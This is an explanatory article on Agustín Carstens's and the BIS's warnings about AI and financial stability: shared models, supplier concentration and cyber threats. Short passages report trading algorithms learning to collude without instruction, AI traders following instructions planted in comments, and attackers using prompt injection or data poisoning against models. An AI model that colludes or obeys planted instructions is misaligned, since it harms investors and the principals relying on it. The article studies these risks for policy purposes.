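# Agustín Carstens on AI and financial stability: herding, concentration and cyber threats

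## What Carstens and the BIS said about AI

Agustín Carstens is a Mexican economist who headed the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, from December 2017 to June 2025. During 2024 he and the BIS warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could add to systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide payments, credit or other basic services. They warned that financial institutions might act alike because they run the same models, that they might come to depend on a few technology suppliers, and that criminals would gain better tools for attack and fraud. Most of the detail came from the BIS, and Carstens said rather little about these risks while he ran it. Shared models became his main worry about AI only in 2026, after he had left.

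Carstens started on the Bank of Mexico's foreign exchange desk in 1980. Two years later the country ran out of reserves and gave up its fixed exchange rate. In his farewell speech, published in the BIS's *Central banking in times of digitalisation and fragmentation* (2025), he said that crisis led to his life's work of finding policy frameworks that would spare countries such collapses. He earned a doctorate at Chicago, served as a deputy head of the International Monetary Fund from 2003 to 2006 and as Mexico's finance minister from December 2006 to December 2009, and then governed the Bank of Mexico until he moved to the BIS in Basel. He had sat on the BIS's board since 2011, according to *Agustín Carstens on Central Banking Developments and Challenges Ahead*, a podcast from the Group of Thirty, a club of senior financial officials and economists to which he belongs.

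### What the BIS can and cannot do

The BIS, founded in 1930, takes deposits from central banks, does research for them and gives their officials a place to meet. It has few powers and cannot inspect commercial banks or write rules for them. National authorities do that work, and in the euro area European authorities do part of it. Supervisors examine individual financial institutions and regulators write the rules those institutions must follow, though many authorities do both.

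The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the BIS hosts, sets minimum international standards for banks, such as how much capital they must hold against losses. The central bank governors of the G10 group of rich countries created it in 1974. Its standards are "soft law", meaning that they do not bind a country until it adopts them. Carstens (2024), in *The Basel Committee at 50*, counted more than 120 jurisdictions that had adopted the Committee's main texts. He later defended soft law because it is fast and flexible and leaves the political decision with each country, but he conceded that some countries had delayed the latest package, Basel III, or departed from it.

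The Committee's remit also covers only banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments set up in 2009, monitors the whole financial system, including other kinds of lenders and investors, and coordinates the bodies that write standards. It too can only make recommendations. Its chair, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, has sent out a letter on the risks of AI, which the Mexican outlet GlobalMedia treated as an alarm for the whole G20 in *Alerta a México y al G20 por riesgos de IA*. Warnings about AI from officials in Basel therefore have no legal effect unless they persuade national authorities to act.

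### April to June 2024: a joke, a chapter and a short paragraph

On 24 April 2024, Carstens told banking supervisors gathered in Basel for the Basel Committee's 50th anniversary that he had asked ChatGPT what the city is known for. It listed art, culture, the pharmaceutical industry and the carnival, but not the Committee. "Clearly, ChatGPT has some way to go before we can rely on it," Carstens said.

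Carstens discussed technology more seriously later, in the last of three questions he left with the audience. He asked how supervisors could use new technology to do their existing work better and, "more fundamentally", how regulation and supervision should adapt as technology changes the nature of banking. His example was the banking turmoil of 2023, when faster payments had made it harder to keep enough cash at hand. He was talking about digital technology in general and, apart from the joke, did not mention AI.

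The BIS's full treatment followed two months later, on 25 June, when it released the third chapter of its Annual Economic Report five days ahead of the rest. *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024) is an institutional text, not Carstens's own. The BIS publishes its annual report in its own name, whereas its BIS Papers series carries a notice that the views are the authors' own. The chapter is analysis and does not bind supervisors. Hyun Song Shin, then the BIS's head of research, presented its argument at the bank's annual general meeting on 30 June. His presentation, Shin (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and the economy*, calls it "this year's special chapter", but carries a notice that the views are personal.

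In the chapter, the BIS expected more convincing phishing emails, more malware and attacks on the AI models themselves. It worried about biased lending decisions, breaches of privacy, dependence on a few providers of models, poorly understood new products, and algorithms that collude without being instructed to. It also warned that institutions relying on the same handful of algorithms could worsen "herding", runs and fire sales. A fire sale is forced selling that pushes prices down and so forces others to sell. Herding, strictly, means institutions following one another's actions, but official texts often also use the word for correlated behaviour, where institutions act alike because they share a model, data or a supplier. Because the chapter's warning is about shared algorithms, it mostly describes correlated behaviour.

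Warnings about herding were a small part of what the BIS said about AI. The passage on shared algorithms is one paragraph in a long chapter, much of which is about how AI could improve lending, money-laundering checks, productivity and central banks' own forecasting. None of the four "key takeaways" at the top of the chapter mentions herding. The accompanying press release, the BIS's *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024), urged central banks to "embrace" the technology. Its opening points give more sophisticated cyber attacks as the example of a risk, and herding, runs and fire sales appear later in the text.

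In its June 2024 chapter, the BIS judged that AI could not yet handle tasks needing logical reasoning and judgment, which is clearly no longer true. Its warning about shared algorithms still holds, because a common model can lead many institutions to act the same way at once, however capable it is. Better models may even strengthen the warning, since the BIS tied the danger to systems that make decisions without a human and far faster than one, and firms have more reason to hand decisions to more capable systems.

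At the same annual meeting, Carstens (2024) spoke mostly about inflation and public debt in *Laying a robust macro-financial foundation for the future*. He hoped that AI might revive productivity growth ("there are no guarantees"), called its rise a challenge for central banks, and left the explanation to Shin. He thought AI would affect financial stability, among other things, but named no particular danger. His one proposal on AI was that central banks form a "community of practice" to share data, knowledge and tools.

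### The Frankfurt speech of 3 September 2024

Carstens gave his own list of risks at a dinner in Frankfurt, before a joint conference of the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Carstens (2024), in *Strong together*, was mainly defending Basel III and international cooperation. Towards the end he offered the digitalisation of finance as an example of a problem that supervisors need to face together. Two of the risks he named were old ones that technology may make worse:

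- liquidity stress, which can become more acute because customers are able to withdraw deposits so quickly;
- procyclicality, the tendency of finance to amplify swings, lending and buying more in good times and less in bad ones, which automated models may aggravate.

The others he thought likely to be new territory for banking supervisors:

- heightened cyber risk and sophisticated digital fraud;
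- concentration risk from reliance on critical third parties, that is, outside suppliers whose failure would disrupt many institutions at once;
- the ethics of using AI models;
- the proper use and governance of personal data.

Carstens named AI in only one of these, the item on ethics. "Automated models" includes AI, but also older tools such as trading programs and the statistical models that banks have used for decades to score borrowers. Phone banking lets people withdraw deposits quickly, with or without AI. Carstens did not use the word "herding" or mention cloud companies, though these are an obvious example of a critical third party. He gave each risk only a clause, without describing a mechanism or citing evidence.

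A little further on, he addressed AI specifically, saying that recent advances "warrant particular attention". He then discussed the staff, skills and money that supervisors would need.

The speech was still reported as a warning about AI. The Mexican journalist Sergio Ángeles wrote that Carstens had warned of new threats arising from the use of AI, and then gave the items on the Frankfurt list. That goes further than the text of the speech, but the reading is understandable. Ten weeks earlier, a chapter from the BIS, which Carstens headed, had explicitly tied several of the same risks to AI, and he almost certainly knew about it. It is reasonable to read the speech alongside the chapter, but the chapter's wording, including its 2024 discussion of "herding", should be attributed to the BIS rather than to Carstens.

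### Tokenisation first, AI some way behind

His other appearances that autumn suggest that his enthusiasm lay with the BIS Innovation Hub, which builds experimental technology with central banks, and the "Finternet", a plan for linking financial systems that he had written with the Indian technologist Nandan Nilekani. On 26 September he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about technology and the future of the financial system. Jacobson (2024), in *MIT DCI Hosts a Fireside Chat with Dr. Agustín Carstens*, reports that he discussed both projects there, but does not mention AI.

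In *The future of finance*, his remarks of 31 October at a banking conference in Madrid, Carstens (2024) discussed tokenisation, which means recording money and other assets as digital tokens on programmable ledgers so that payment and delivery can happen in one step. He also listed the six themes of the Innovation Hub's work, which include cyber security and tools for supervisors. AI was not one of the six, a notable gap for a central banker answering questions on the future of finance two years after ChatGPT appeared.

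Carstens returned to AI in *Navigating economic challenges* (Carstens, 2025), his farewell address to the BIS's annual conference on 27 June 2025. He closed with six challenges for the years ahead and discussed AI under the fifth, the need to invest in technology. He said that authorities had to understand such tools and use them, and that "there is a sense that we are falling behind". His concern was that officials could not keep up, and he said little about what banks might do with AI. When he spoke of the great risks that financial technology poses, his example was stablecoins, privately issued tokens that are meant to hold a fixed value against an ordinary currency.

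The BIS volume with the farewell speech also contains a tribute by Roberto Campos Neto, a former governor of Brazil's central bank. He talked at some length about AI, including the falling cost of running models and the unknown cost of governing them, and said Carstens had in some way anticipated or discussed everything Campos Neto was about to mention. That seems too generous on AI, because the two works he cited as evidence are about payments and the Finternet.

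After leaving the BIS, Carstens again warned that central banks lag in technological development, according to a headline on *Inteligencia artificial*, the trade publication Central Banking's Spanish-language page of AI coverage.

### Zurich, 2026: the same AI everywhere

Carstens's emphasis had moved by 2026, when he spoke about AI, stablecoins and central bank digital currencies in his welcome address at the Point Zero Forum in Zurich, a meeting of financial officials and technology firms. The fullest account of his remarks on AI is *Point Zero Forum 2026 Welcome Address by Agustín Carstens* (2026), a summary by the organiser, the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), that accompanies a video of the speech.

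In that account, his concern has shifted from a fault inside any one bank to dozens of systemically important institutions (those whose failure could endanger the rest) running AI that relies on the same data, vendors and underlying logic. A single signal could then trigger the same response everywhere, with no human judgment in between. GFTN calls this "systemic groupthink", but its account is a summary, not a transcript, so the phrase may be Carstens's or the summariser's. *Do Stablecoins Need More Momentum?*, from the trade outlet DisruptionBanking, confirms that he spoke about AI that morning but quotes him only on other subjects.

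He also asked who is responsible when an AI system's decision does real harm: the institution, the vendor, or whoever assembled the training data. That question was not on the Frankfurt list. GFTN does not mention cyber attacks among his worries, and it mentions fraud only as something banks use AI to catch. The point about automated models, which had taken up half a sentence in 2024, was now central to his argument. This was much closer to the BIS chapter than to anything he had said while he ran the BIS.

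His position has also changed. GFTN lists him as a board member of the Swiss bank UBS, a member of the payments company Visa's Economic Empowerment Institute, and a member of GFTN's own International Advisory Board, so GFTN was summarising one of its own advisers. UBS is one of the systemically important banks he was talking about, which gives him a close view of the problem and a stake in how authorities respond to it.

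### His successor and the debt behind the AI boom

Pablo Hernández de Cos, who became governor of the Bank of Spain and then, in 2019, chair of the Basel Committee, succeeded Carstens in July 2025. In a speech at a financial technology fair in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (Hernández de Cos, 2026), he named two threats to stability. One was cyber risk, already a concern in 2024, because attackers need to find only one weakness while defenders must protect everything. The other was the AI investment boom, which had no equivalent on Carstens's list.

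The five biggest technology companies were set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026. The industry expected worldwide AI investment to rise from about $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. The largest firms were spending more than their cash flow, so they were borrowing, increasingly through private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-banks. Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it, because chip makers and cloud companies take stakes in AI firms that commit to buying their chips and computing power in return. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the companies are worth or who would lose if one of them failed.

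Hernández de Cos argued that if returns disappoint, companies will cut back and the boom could become a bust. Competition makes this more likely, because each firm fears falling behind and may build more than it can use. He compared the boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom years, all cases in which the technology was real but investors put in more than they could get back. A fall in share prices might do more damage now, since households hold more of their wealth in shares and American stocks make up so much of the world market. Exporters are exposed as well. In South Korea, five firms brought in about 43% of export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years before. He did not predict a crash, but said the scale and speed of the boom called for some caution.

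The risks on the Frankfurt list all arise as finance itself goes digital, but this danger could reach even a lender that had never used an AI model, through heavy losses on loans to data centres. The elements of the danger were already present in June 2024, when Carstens warned about private credit and stretched asset prices at the annual meeting, and the BIS put worldwide AI spending in 2023 at more than $150 billion. But he did not connect his warning with AI, and the BIS counted the spending as a boost to demand.

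In Mumbai, Hernández de Cos also said that a few giant firms dominate the supply of chips, cloud computing and models. He treated this as a problem of national economic strategy and did not address what would happen to banks that all rent from the same firms or all act on the same model's output.

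## Herding: when institutions rely on the same models

Suppose three funds sell the same bank's bonds on the same morning. If the second and third sell because they see the first selling, they are herding. If all three sell because they use the same model and it rates the bonds a sell, their behaviour is correlated but is not herding, since each would have sold without seeing the others' trades.

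Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, use the strict sense of herding, in which investors disregard their own information and follow the market. This can be sensible, as when a depositor joins the queue outside a bank that really is insolvent, whatever she believed the day before. Hansen and Lee also mention "spurious herding", an older term for traders who act alike because their private information happens to coincide. Correlated behaviour through a shared model is close to that, except that the similarity comes from the model rather than from chance.

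Colluding traders, by contrast, restrain themselves to protect a joint profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether software can learn to do this on its own. They had algorithms that learn by trial and error trade repeatedly as well-informed speculators in a simulated market. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, identifies the method as Q-learning, which is much older and simpler than a language model. Heavy trading moves the price and reveals what a speculator knows, so the speculators all earn more if they all trade lightly. The algorithms learned to do so "without agreement, communication, or intent". In some conditions, the threat of retaliation sustained this restraint: when a price move suggested that one speculator had traded heavily, the rest traded aggressively. In others, the algorithms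 had learned badly and dropped aggressive strategies too soon.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asked how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. That is a fair question for a court, but other investors lose the same money whether or not there was an agreement. For financial stability, it matters more that this kind of collusion makes traders hold back. It harms competition and makes prices less informative, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden wave of selling.

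### From one model's output to a fire sale

In its 2024 chapter, the BIS warned that institutions using the same algorithms could worsen "herding, liquidity hoarding, runs and fire sales". Liquidity hoarding means that banks keep cash they would normally lend to one another, because they expect to need it or no longer trust the borrower. In a run, depositors or other short-term lenders all demand their money back at once. The bank has lent most of it out for years and cannot repay everyone, so those who ask first are more likely to be repaid. Either can end in a fire sale, because a bank short of cash has to sell what it owns. A shared model could trigger any of these, for example by leading many banks to stop lending to the same borrower on the same day.

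The argument was not new. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) had reported a warning about hoarding, runs and fire sales seven months earlier. The BIS did not spell out the steps, of which there are four:

1. Institutions use similar models and data.
2. Similar models give similar answers.
3. The answers become actions quickly and with little human checking.
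4. The actions move prices enough to set off more of the same.

Financial institutions were alike long before AI. The scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, point out in *AI and systemic risk* (ESRB, 2025) that everyone in finance learns the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers of risk-management systems hold more than half of that market. The market for language models is even more concentrated. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites an estimate that three providers receive 88% of what companies spend on access to these models.

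The usual objection is that banks train these models further on their own data and feed them confidential records. That should reduce herding considerably where decisions depend mainly on private data, as in lending to small firms. It helps less in trading, where everyone reads the same news and sees the same prices. *Fin-Bias* (2026) compared models' stock ratings with those of human analysts. The commercial models already agreed closely with the analysts, and models of nearly every kind agreed more when the text they were given contained the analyst's rating. Different models can therefore give the same answer because they were given the same report.

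Evidence on how similar the models' answers are is mixed. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. After accounting for the gap between the price and the asset's true value, they found that the models' trades were still correlated, and more strongly among the more capable models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference. If that holds up, a bank cannot avoid the problem by switching suppliers. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the result is probably less certain than the statistics suggest.

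*AI Financial Advice* (2026) likewise reports very similar patterns in the advice that alternative models give households. But in *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), three popular models each answered an investor questionnaire a hundred times, and their average answers mostly differed. Whether models agree may depend on the situation. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), models from three developers all sold their entire holding in response to one fake press release, but they responded differently to three other hoaxes that had moved real markets.

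Institutions also have different clients and mandates, so they give their models different instructions, which changes the output. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found that changing a client's answer to one question about risk moved the recommended share of stocks by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, whereas repeating the same prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2. But *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that some models recommended much the same investments to different clients. Even models that adapt to their clients can all sell at once, because mandates mostly set how much risk a client takes, while a fire sale depends on which way everyone moves. A cautious client's model might cut stocks from 40% to 30% on the same day that a bold client's model cuts them from 80% to 60%.

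AI traders that encode market conditions in the same way can make different forecasts while markets are calm and still converge under stress, according to the summary of *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) in *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026). If so, a supervisor who checked only calm periods would miss the danger.

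The weakest part of the argument in 2024 was the step from models' answers to institutions' actions. The BIS saw AI's clearest gains in back-end processing, compliance, fraud detection and customer service, and a customer service chatbot's mistake about a mortgage would not cause a fire sale. Hansen and Lee (2026) still described AI adoption as being in its early stages when they presented a later draft of their paper in June. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, all individuals rather than banks, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions.

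Having a person approve each decision may protect less against herding than it seems to. The ESRB's advisers cite an experiment in which people who knew that advice came from an AI followed it even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. If ten risk managers defer to the same AI recommendation in this way, their approvals add no independent judgment.

A final, serious objection is that when many funds sell for no good reason, the price falls below what the asset is worth, and anyone with cash and a different view can profit by buying. Flash crashes, in which trading programs drive prices down within minutes, partly support this. The ESRB's advisers note that prices have quickly recovered and that only a few institutions have suffered. But buyers need time and cash, and trading halts can provide only time. In a crisis, buyers may also be obeying the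 same risk limits as the sellers.

### Thirty institutions and one model

A small calculation shows what correlation does. Suppose that on any given day each of n = 30 institutions sells with probability p = 0.1. Let ρ be the correlation between any two institutions' decisions, which is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. On average 10% of them sell, whatever ρ is. The variance of the share that sells is

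p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

and its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far the share typically strays from 10%. Dividing n by the term in square brackets gives the number of fully independent institutions that would produce the same spread.

| Correlation ρ | Average share selling | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.5 points | 30 |
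| 0.1 | 10% | 10.8 points | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 21.6 points | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 30 points | 1 |

The correlation between any two institutions' decisions is exactly 0.5 if all thirty follow one shared model on half of all days and decide independently on the rest, with a one-in-ten chance of selling in either case. All thirty then sell together on one day in twenty. If they always decided independently, ten or more would sell on the same day only about once in 2,200 days.

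The correlated market also looks calmer most of the time. Nobody sells on about 47% of days, compared with 4% under independence. Prices would barely move on those days, and a risk manager looking at a quiet month might conclude that the market had become safer. Dealers can usually find buyers at a small discount when three institutions sell, but when thirty sell, the price has to fall until somebody outside the group buys. The formula keeps p fixed at 0.1, but in a real fire sale the lower price pushes more institutions past their loss limits, so p rises in the next round.

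Adding more institutions does not solve this. With ρ at 0.5, the standard deviation falls only from 21.6 points to 21.2 as their number grows without limit. Ross and colleagues found a similar floor in their seven models, where averaging over ever more models could cut the variance of the leftover trades only to about half that of a single model. This implies a ρ of roughly 0.48, but that figure comes from language models answering test scenarios and does not measure the correlation between real banks.

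Kohli used the figure of 0.48 to study AI agents that manage money for private clients. He made some allowance for varied mandates by assuming that 40% of the variation in the agents' views comes from each client's own circumstances. By his calculation, millions of clients still amount to about 2.0 independent investors if usage is as concentrated as it is among consumer chatbots, and 2.7 if it is as concentrated as companies' spending on models. Spreading the clients evenly over many providers would raise the number only to 3.5.

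### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. These were "quantitative" funds, which picked stocks by statistical rules, without modern AI. Such funds buy shares that look cheap and bet against shares that look expensive, so movements in the whole market should hardly affect them. By 8 August one Highbridge fund had lost 18% since the start of the month, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Goldman Sachs fund had lost more than 30% in a week.

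The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had to study them indirectly. They built typical portfolios from five well-known measures, such as the ratio of a company's book value to its share price, and simulated their performance. They also analysed about 805 million trades in the shares of the American companies in the S&P 1500 index. (Andrew Lo also co-wrote the 2026 study by Ross and colleagues.)

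In Khandani and Lo's reconstruction, one or more large portfolios began selling in July. On the morning of 6 August the selling grew much heavier, probably because a fund needed cash or had to reduce its borrowing, quite possibly after losses in an unrelated market. The sales moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Those funds then hit their loss limits and sold too, which moved prices further. From 8 August, firms that normally earn a small profit by buying from hurried sellers reduced the amount they were willing to risk. The strategies rebounded strongly on 10 August, but several managers had already collapsed. Khandani and Lo call their account speculative and tell readers to be suitably sceptical.

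If they are right, all four steps of the argument occurred. The funds had arrived at similar portfolios, largely from the same published research, and automatic limits turned losses into sales. The traders who should have taken the other side were absent for a couple of days, which was long enough. The funds didn't have to copy each other, so this was correlated behaviour and not herding in the strict sense. They didn't need a common supplier either, so a rule against relying on one vendor would probably have done little. Borrowed money mattered a great deal, because a fund without debts could have waited for the rebound.

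The episode is weaker as evidence of systemic risk because the losses seemed to be concentrated among funds of one type. Carstens warned in Zurich that dozens of the most important institutions could all depend on the same AI model.

### AI traders in the laboratory

Hansen and Lee repeated Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 herding experiment with language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London. Traders act one at a time on an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and, before receiving a private signal that is right 70% of the time, says what it would do if the signal were good and if it were bad. A trader that would buy in both cases is ignoring its own information, and if most earlier traders also bought, it is herding. In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following one's own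 signal is always the better strategy. In the other, the price lags behind, and following the crowd is sometimes better.

The four models tested, from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, followed their private signals in an average of 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models never herded in either version, but the professionals had herded in only about 5% or 6% of decisions. Most of the gap came from other departures from the private signals, such as declining to trade.

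The models' independence also came partly from a mistake. In one round, the earlier trades had mostly been purchases and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sold because it reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, but the asset was worth 83 once the information in the earlier trades was included. The models herded in 47% of decisions when Hansen and Lee told them when following the crowd would be profitable, and a firm that wants profits would presumably give them similar guidance. The share of decisions that followed the signal fell from about 98% to 51% when red stood for good news and green for bad. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which puts language models through a classic experiment on price bubbles, also reports behaviour much like that of human investors.

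A larger problem with applying the experiment to shared models is that it gives each trader a separate signal. In the second version, three of the four models always followed their own signal. If such models all received the same news instead, they would all trade the same way, so the trait that keeps them from herding would make their behaviour more correlated. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu asks what counts as private information for an AI when almost everything it can read is public. Hansen and Lee leave shared models to future research. They suggest that reliance on private information could make markets' reactions more varied, but that follows only if the information really is private.

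Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of AI traders rose, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. Acting alike helped because the agents had fairly accurate information. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as under random trading. But the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the test may partly have measured how readily models obey instructions in the text they read.

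Even this market had only one asset, and its traders were not institutions. They had no depositors who might run, no lenders demanding repayment and no confidential data. None of these experiments shows what happens when many institutions, each with its own debts and mandate, rely on one model as prices fall.

### Shared opinions and shared risk rules

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, tried to estimate the effect from real holdings. In their theory, correlated signals alone make prices more volatile, but the correlation magnifies extreme losses only if AI predictions also influence the values the models are meant to predict. This can happen when developers retrain models on prices that earlier predictions have moved. Using the quarterly filings of 10,957 American investment managers from 2013 to 2024, they put the correlation between AI investors' signals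 at about 0.60 and concluded that extreme losses are 18% to 54% larger as a result. The range deserves caution because they inferred the share of managers using AI, about 70%, from how far managers' holdings had converged, and holdings can converge for reasons unrelated to AI.

In Kohli's simulation, market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules rather than shared models. The rules made everyone cut their holdings when prices swung or losses mounted. The AI agents deepened market-wide falls, with extreme losses 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as under an older type of automated adviser that holds the same views but reviews each client about once a month. Spreading clients across more model providers changed those losses by only 0.2%. A shared opinion mostly moves money from one stock to another, so it crowds investors into particular stocks without causing the whole market to fall, much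 as in August 2007. When Kohli varied the settings of the risk rules, spread the trades over several days and limited how many agents could trade at once, extreme losses fell by 63%.

This is the strongest challenge to the BIS's emphasis on shared algorithms, but Kohli's design partly determines the result. His agents' opinions can only tilt a portfolio slightly around a fixed plan, whereas a risk rule can halve a client's holdings. If an institution let a language model decide how much risk to take overall, the model's opinion could change holdings as much as a risk rule does.

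## Dependence on a few providers, cyberattacks and fraud

A fault at a cloud company can stop all the banks that rent its computers, even if they take no advice from its models and make different loans and investments. This concentration risk is separate from correlated behaviour. Banks that share a cloud company can make opposite decisions about the same borrower, and the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues suggested that banks with different suppliers can make similar ones.

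Dependence on a few providers and correlated behaviour need different remedies. A second supplier protects a bank against an outage, but not against correlated behaviour. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep using it if the developer's service fails, but its decisions are still correlated with those of other banks using the same model. In its 2024 chapter, the BIS classed reliance on a few providers as an operational risk and reliance on the same algorithms as a risk to financial stability. These categories overlap somewhat, since an outage that stops enough banks at once also threatens stability.

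### Why there are so few suppliers

*Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), a brief by two BIS economists writing in their own names, describes five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, general-purpose foundation models, and the applications people use. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for the specialised chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had nearly three-quarters of the cloud market, though estimates in the trade publication Retail Banker International add up to no more than 63%. More than 300 foundation models were on the market, but only a handful of firms made them.

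Costs explain much of this concentration. A company has to build data centres, hire engineers and collect data before it earns anything, while each extra customer costs it little, so the largest firms can undercut newcomers. The BIS added a second cause, "data gravity": a company with more data can train better tools, which attract more users, who generate more data. Data gravity probably matters less than the name suggests. Gambacorta and Shreeti point out that the loop is stronger in some uses than in others and that extra data may bring diminishing returns. They also mention DeepSeek, a Chinese model that reportedly cost far less to train than GPT-4.

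Switching suppliers is also expensive. Cloud companies charge customers to move their data out, and software written for one cloud may not run on another. Nvidia bundles its chips with a programming platform that most developers already know.

The same companies also work in several layers of the supply chain. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), another BIS staff paper, found that the big listed American AI firms worked in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also tied the developers they invested in to their own clouds, so a bank that buys models from two developers may still depend on a single cloud provider.

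A cloud failure can stop a bank's app within minutes, while a shortage of chips would slow its plans over months. On any given day, Amazon is therefore a greater danger to banks than Nvidia, even though Nvidia has a near-monopoly on chips and Amazon has a smaller share of the cloud market.

### Thirty banks and one supplier

Suppose 30 banks each have their own supplier, and each supplier is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. On an average day, 0.3 banks are down. Five or more are down on the same day less than once in two centuries, and all 30 practically never are. If the banks instead share one equally reliable supplier, the average is still 0.3, but all 30 go down together on 1% of days, or nearly four times a year.

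Cloud companies can fairly reply that one large supplier is more reliable than thirty small ones. If the shared supplier is down on 0.1% of days instead of 1%, average downtime falls tenfold, but all its customers still lose service at the same time about once every three years.

Which arrangement is better depends on how harm grows with the number of banks down. If 30 banks down together do exactly 30 times the harm of one, the reliable shared supplier is much better. But when only one bank is down, its customers can often pay from an account elsewhere, which they cannot do if every bank is down. The last column of the table assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of banks down, so ten together do a hundred times the harm of one.

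| Arrangement | Average number of banks down | All 30 down together | Average daily harm (one bank down for a day = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 suppliers, each down 1% of days | 0.3 | practically never | 0.39 |
| One supplier, down 1% of days | 0.3 | 3.7 days a year | 9 |
| One supplier, down 0.1% of days | 0.03 | once in 2.7 years | 0.9 |

On that assumption, the shared supplier causes more than twice as much harm on average as the thirty separate ones, despite being ten times as reliable. The square is only a guess at how harm grows. The example also makes the separate suppliers look safer than they may be, because it assumes they have nothing in common that could make them fail together, such as renting from the same cloud provider.

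### The Amazon outage of October 2025

At 7.48 am London time on 20 October 2025, a database service failed in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. By 9.31 am, Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, showed 6,925 reports for Lloyds, according to The Independent. Customers of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to the same banking group, were complaining too. In Australia, customers of the bank ANZ had trouble on and off for much of the day.

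AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the disruption to a flaw in the software that updates the database's internet address, which other programs look up to connect. AWS ran three independent copies of the updating program so that the failure of one would do no damage, but two of them interfered with each other. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no address, and engineers had to fix the problem by hand.

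Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half because other AWS services relied on the database. The system that manages AWS's servers built up such a backlog that it stopped making progress, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Some customers could not log in to manage their systems even in other regions.

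The outage is good evidence that one supplier's fault can reach banks on two continents within hours. AI had no part in it, so it is weak evidence about AI, and it was far from a systemic crisis. Customers who kept live copies of their databases in other regions could still reach them, so a bank can buy some protection. Britain has since named AWS and three other cloud companies as critical third parties, according to the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

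### What the BIS expected of attackers

The thirty-bank calculation assumes outages are accidental, but an attacker can choose the supplier whose failure would hurt the most banks and the day to attack it. A large cloud company can afford better defences than a small one, but it is also a more valuable target.

In 2024 the BIS expected criminals to use AI to write better phishing emails (messages that trick someone into giving up a password or running harmful software), imitate a person's voice or writing style, and create fake video characters. They might also attack AI systems themselves by wording an input so that a model ignores its instructions, or by corrupting the data a model learns from, for example so that a filter no longer recognises phishing emails.

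Central banks' own security staff were fairly relaxed about AI in early 2024. *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a staff paper, reports a January 2024 survey of 32 central bank cyber experts. Of these, 19% agreed completely that AI could bring their organisation more benefits than risks, 56% agreed partly, 19% were neutral and 6% disagreed to some degree. They expected the greatest benefits from automating routine work and responding faster to attacks, and worried most about attackers deceiving staff and about leaks of confidential data.

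This result is weaker evidence about financial stability than it may seem. The question was about using AI inside a central bank, not about how criminals might use it against everyone else. An expert could sensibly want AI for her own team and still think it makes the financial system less safe. The survey also came more than two years before models could carry out long attacks on their own.

### Claude Mythos

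On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws, work out how to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks on its own. Anthropic released it only to selected partners. The BIS staff Bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for finance.

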